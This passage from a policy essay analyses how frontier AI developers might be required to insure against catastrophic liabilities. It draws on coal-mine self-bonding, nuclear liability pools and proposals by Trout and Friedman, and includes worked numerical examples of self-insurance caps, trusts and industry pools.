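The shared layer would also be harder to build for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with about 95 reactors. If five developers had to provide the same $16 billion, and insurance covered $500 million of it, each would owe $3.1 billion after an accident. If the accident bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe almost $3.9 billion each. Google could pay this fairly easily, but OpenAI would have to find the money while losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

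Trout's proposal calls for insurance, so a developer could not meet the requirement by relying on its own finances. The nuclear law is less strict because it also accepts self-insurance, subject to the regulator's conditions. Lawmakers who copied its wording would copy that option too. The law also sets the first layer of protection for large reactors at the amount private insurers will provide on reasonable terms. For AI today, that formula might set the requirement in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

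### Trout's second proposal: the government as insurer

Some AI risks may be too large for any private insurer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover these and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million a year, rising to $1 billion if the chance were one in 1,000. A developer could therefore save a lot of money by persuading the government that its model was safer.

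The fee depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff. To discourage them from giving convenient answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if the other experts are honest too. The method might work less well if most of the experts worked for a few companies with a shared interest in low fees.

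Trout would spend the fees on safety research, adding public money to developers' voluntary contributions. The quadratic financing formula favours projects that several developers support. It calculates a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which $12 million is public.

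A developer could not use its own balance sheet to avoid the fee, because it would have to pay in cash every year. But if the government spends the fees on research, there is no reserve for victims, and taxpayers would have to pay most of the cost of a catastrophe. The research would need to reduce the risk enough to justify going without a reserve.

Some industry officials have also called for a government backstop for AI liabilities. Without a compulsory fee based on risk, a backstop would give developers the same protection and remove much of their financial reason to make their models safer.

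## What the coal case shows about AI developers insuring themselves

No published work appears to compare AI developers with self-bonded coal companies. Proposals for covering AI catastrophes draw on other precedents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) draws on nuclear power and on the terrorism cover that insurers withdrew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) starts from the state funds that pay the customers of failed insurers. The parallels with coal are therefore inferences, and some are much closer than others.

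### What carries over

Under a test like the one for coal companies, a regulator could judge a developer by accounts nearly 15 months old. At OpenAI's latest rate of operating losses, a developer would lose about $55 billion over five quarters, none of which would appear in those accounts. Old accounts could also understate a developer's financial strength, because developers' revenue is growing quickly and they can raise billions within weeks.

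The risk may change even faster than the finances. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold in 15 months, so the accounts could predate the AI model that caused the harm. Because AI changes so quickly, they expect insurers' statistical models to lag behind the technology. They want insurers to set prices partly by testing how each system performs, which a balance sheet doesn't show.

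OSMRE could at least use financial ratios that EPA had derived by comparing bankrupt companies with survivors. No leading AI developer has gone bankrupt yet, so a regulator would have to guess which ratios predict bankruptcy.

Coal companies' assets lost value just as their promises came due, and an AI developer's could too. Measuring a developer by its tangible net worth would exclude much of what makes it valuable, leaving mainly cash, chips and data centres. Cash keeps its value in a disaster, which gives Anthropic an advantage over a company whose wealth is mostly mines. But Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, so it may spend the cash before any victim can claim it. Chips are more like mining equipment, because their price would fall if several developers had to sell at once.

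Trout and colleagues explain that a catastrophic failure at one AI developer might make share prices fall and lenders cautious just when that developer needed new money to pay claims. AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release in 2022. A sharp fall in share prices would therefore also hurt insurers through their investments.

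A developer's corporate structure could also make self-insurance less reliable. To self-bond, Peabody relied on a subsidiary whose accounts left out the parent's debts. An AI group could have the opposite problem if a subsidiary with little money trained and sold the model while the parent held the group's funds. A parent does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so victims might have a claim only against the subsidiary. There is no evidence that developers have organised themselves this way to avoid liability, but a regulator would need to check. Coal regulators found such checks hard. OSMRE officials told GAO that links between parents and subsidiaries had become so complex that assessing a large coal company often took financial expertise. The agency had designed its 1983 test to make that expertise unnecessary.

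Finally, a government might hesitate to enforce the rules against a developer it depended on, as Wyoming did with Alpha. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If one closed, many businesses would need a replacement at once. Friedman adds that it may be better to rescue a developer after a catastrophe if it is close to a safety breakthrough, or if its staff and technology would otherwise go to a less scrupulous rival. He may be right about a particular company, but every large developer could make this argument, and one that expects a rescue has less reason to pay for cover.

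### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $300 billion of tangible assets and owes $100 billion, all of it secured on those assets. Its tangible net worth is $200 billion, so the coal rules' 25 percent cap would let it self-insure up to $50 billion. One of its models then causes a disaster. Customers leave, a court orders the company to withdraw the model, and the resale price of its chips collapses. Before the company pays any victims, its assets fall to $140 billion and its tangible net worth falls 80 percent, to $40 billion.

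The 80 percent figure is an assumption, since no developer has been through such a disaster. But it is not extreme by coal's standards. Peabody's net worth fell by about two-thirds in the slump of 2015, even though the slump destroyed none of its mines.

| Loss to victims | Covered by the developer's promise | Developer can pay | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
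| $100 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $40 billion | $960 billion |

Self-insurance is enough for the $10 billion loss, provided the developer can turn its assets into cash quickly. The larger losses have precedents outside AI. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

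In the two larger disasters, the developer cannot pay even the $50 billion it promised. A 25 percent cap leaves enough money only if net worth falls by no more than 75 percent. An 80 percent fall would require a cap of 20 percent, and a 90 percent fall would require a cap of 10 percent, like the Interior Department's main limit for offshore oil spills. A lower cap makes the promise more reliable but smaller, and it adds no money for victims. At 10 percent, the developer could promise $20 billion and would have to find cover elsewhere for the rest.

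How much victims recover also depends on whether the developer's debt is secured. If the $100 billion of debt were unsecured, lenders and victims would share the remaining $140 billion in proportion to what each was owed. Victims would then receive $70 billion after the $100 billion loss and about $127 billion after the $1 trillion loss, instead of $40 billion in each case. A test based on net worth would not detect this difference, because the developer's net worth is the same whether or not its debt is secured.

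### What does not carry over

A coal company knows when it opens a mine that it will have to restore the land. Engineers can estimate the cost, and the company can do some of the work while it is still mining. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and nobody can survey the damage in advance. Coal regulators often set bonds too low even though restoration costs are easier to predict.

This uncertainty weakens the case for full collateral. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If holding $100 billion in safe assets lowered the developer's return by 5 percentage points, it would cost $5 billion a year, 50 times the expected loss. A coal company will eventually need the money it sets aside for reclamation, but the developer would probably never use its fund. Sharing the risk among many companies or investors is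 much cheaper, as long as disasters do not strike them all at once.

The order of events also differs. In the coal case, prices fell, the companies ran short of money, and their failure created a risk that a known liability would go unpaid. An AI developer could be in excellent financial health until its own model caused the loss that bankrupted it. Wyoming could see from Alpha's accounts, though late, that the company was in trouble, but a regulator could not tell from a developer's financial ratios that a model was about to fail.

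A coal state could also ask a struggling company to reclaim mined land faster, which would shrink the liability. A developer's nearest equivalent is to make its models safer or withdraw them, but neither reduces what it owes for a catastrophe that has already happened.

After an AI disaster, governments might have less power over the developer than they had over Alpha's lenders, who needed permits and federal leases to mine in Wyoming. People harmed by an AI system would mostly have claims for money, so black lung compensation is probably a closer precedent than mine reclamation. A legislature could give governments some of that power by making financial assurance a condition of operating the most capable models, so that nobody could take over a bankrupt developer's business without providing it.

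Some losses would be too large for any fund to cover. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, so a single $1 trillion loss would have used up nearly all of it. Trout (2024) notes that even governments could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened human existence. An insurance requirement is useful against such a risk only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

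### The case for self-insurance

Developers can fairly say that they have little choice but to insure themselves, because insurers now offer them at most hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. A law that demanded $50 billion of private insurance would stop them from operating. But a rule for AI could accept several kinds of assurance and still reject a developer's unsecured promise to pay, as BLM's rule does for hardrock mines.

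Trout and colleagues think the market could also grow, with businesses that use AI agents buying billions of dollars of cover by 2030, if insurers pooled their data and agreed on standards. But they do not expect ordinary insurers to provide most of the money for catastrophes caused by frontier developers.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Setting the money aside from the start means victims do not depend on the developer's solvency, but it also makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues say such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Investors would know much less than the developer about how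 dangerous its models were, so somebody would still have to assess the risk for them.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, modelled on the nuclear scheme, for losses too large for the private market to cover.

Large technology groups have a better claim to self-insure than coal companies did, because most of their income comes from businesses other than AI. A large company can survive a large uninsured loss, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it more than $60 billion, little of it insured. But a second business can also add risk. Debt from metallurgical coal endangered the reclamation of mines that produced coal for power stations. Advertising and office software are probably safer than metallurgical coal, but their profits help victims only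 if the parent company is liable, and a $1 trillion loss would be about ten times Alphabet's 2024 profit.

Another argument for self-insurance is that a company takes more care when its own money is at risk than when an insurer will cover part of the loss. But a self-insured developer can leave the public with whatever losses it cannot pay. In the worked example, the owners can lose at most the developer's $200 billion net worth. A safety measure that removed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $200 million a year to the owners, before counting the future profits they would also lose. Friedman thinks competition reduces care further, because a developer that moves staff and computing power to safety may fall behind rivals that do not.

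An insurer could correct this by charging more for dangerous models. Drawing on how cyber insurance has worked, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that insurers will. If they are right, compulsory insurance might compensate victims without making models safer. One response is to combine it with a large deductible, so that the developer pays the first part of every loss. The owners would then still have a reason to prevent smaller accidents, even if the insurer set its prices badly.

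Compulsory cover would also be harder for small developers to afford, but self-insurance favours large companies too. In the preamble to its 1983 rule, OSMRE accepted that its test would exclude some financially sound small and medium-sized operators. Under the same 25 percent cap, a developer worth $200 billion could self-insure $50 billion, while one worth $1 billion could self-insure $250 million. If each had to cover a potential loss of $50 billion, the larger company could self-insure all of it, while the smaller would have to buy $49.75 billion of cover.

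A Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy offers some evidence on what happens without that option. The economist Judson Boomhower found that small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger companies that had better records. The rule did hold companies back, but some of them had been relying on others to pay for their damage. That may be less true of AI start-ups. Lawmakers could exempt developers of less capable models, as California's safety law does by applying its main duties only above certain levels of revenue and computing power.

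### Design choices

In 1983 OSMRE declined to require coal companies to set aside liquid assets that no other creditor could claim, partly because of the extra paperwork and analysis. For AI developers, the administrative cost of such a requirement would be small compared with the sums involved.

Suppose the developer in the example puts $50 billion of its $200 billion net worth into government bonds, held by an independent trustee for future victims. If the other $150 billion loses 80 percent of its value, $80 billion is available after the disaster, compared with $40 billion without the trust. The gain is smaller if the company would have held the $50 billion in cash anyway, though the trust still prevents managers from spending it and lenders from taking it. If the bonds return 5 percentage points less than the company would otherwise earn, the trust costs $2.5 billion a year. A captive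 insurer offers similar protection only if it keeps the money out of the parent's reach, which means not lending it back to the parent, as Arch Western did with the money it borrowed in 2004.

A cheaper arrangement is to start with a smaller fund and require more collateral as the danger grows. The regulator has to demand that collateral early, as Wyoming's late order to Alpha showed. It could act sooner on a cut in a developer's credit rating than on the developer's annual accounts, but a developer with an excellent rating can still have a dangerous model.

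Regulators could therefore also use technical triggers, such as a serious incident or a test showing that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to post the extra collateral before releasing the model, while it still had customers and investors. If the rule fixed the amounts in advance, officials would not have to decide during a crisis how much a weakened company could afford, though they might still be tempted to grant exceptions. Developers would have a reason to avoid tests that could cost them billions, so someone independent would need to run the tests.

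A group-wide guarantee would stop a parent from leaving the liability in a weak subsidiary. The ultimate parent would sign it, along with any subsidiary with substantial cash, chips or rights to the models. The regulator would apply its financial test to the whole group's accounts, including guarantees given to lenders. That test would have exposed Peabody's weakness by the end of 2014.

Joint ventures need similar treatment. When OSMRE wrote the 1983 rule, one commenter wanted each partner in a coal venture to guarantee only its own share of the cost. OSMRE made every partner liable for the full amount, so that each had a reason to keep the venture going until the land was restored. A legislature could apply the same rule to companies that train a model together. Some investors might then stay away, and the venture would lose any money and oversight they would have brought.

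A cap on self-insurance works only if it applies to the total a developer has promised across all jurisdictions. If California, New York and the European Union each accepted a $50 billion promise from the developer in the example, each promise would fall within a 25 percent cap, but the total would be $150 billion, or 75 percent of the developer's net worth. Governments would need a shared register of these promises, which coal states lacked.

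The register would also have to include promises to cover other risks. OSMRE left a coal company's self-bonds for other kinds of operation out of its cap because it assumed the company's accounts would list them as liabilities. But accounts may not list a promise to pay for a disaster that has not happened. Governments would also have to agree on which assets to count. The coal cap uses only net worth in the United States, because assets abroad are harder to recover in a bankruptcy. An AI developer's data centres may be spread across several countries, and each government might rely on the same ones.

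An industry pool would add other companies' money to what the responsible developer could pay. Under Friedman's proposal, if that developer ran out of money, the others would cover the remaining damages, with larger shares for those whose computing power, model size and AI revenue suggested greater risk. Each company would then have a financial reason to monitor its rivals and share safety tools with them. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the one American nuclear operators use. Either design would need careful rules on competition because rivals would have to cooperate closely.

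If four other developers split the unpaid losses in the worked example equally, each would owe $15 billion after the $100 billion disaster and $240 billion after the $1 trillion one. Google might be able to manage $15 billion, but that is more than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for a quarter. Bills of $240 billion each could bankrupt most of the industry. The disaster might also scare off the investors that all five companies depended on, much as a coal slump increases the claims on West Virginia's bond pool and reduces its income. A pool that collects contributions in advance is safer than one that bills its members after a loss, but it ties up money that may never be needed.

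The pool would also need a way to recover money from a developer that survived. Friedman suggests treating other companies' payments as loans if the pool pays before the responsible developer is insolvent. Otherwise the pool could make it easier for a developer to shed its debts, as the black lung trust fund may have done for Alpha. A pool or federal backstop for AI could pay victims immediately and still keep a claim on the reorganised developer's future profits, if the law ranked that claim ahead of those of lenders seeking to take over its best assets.
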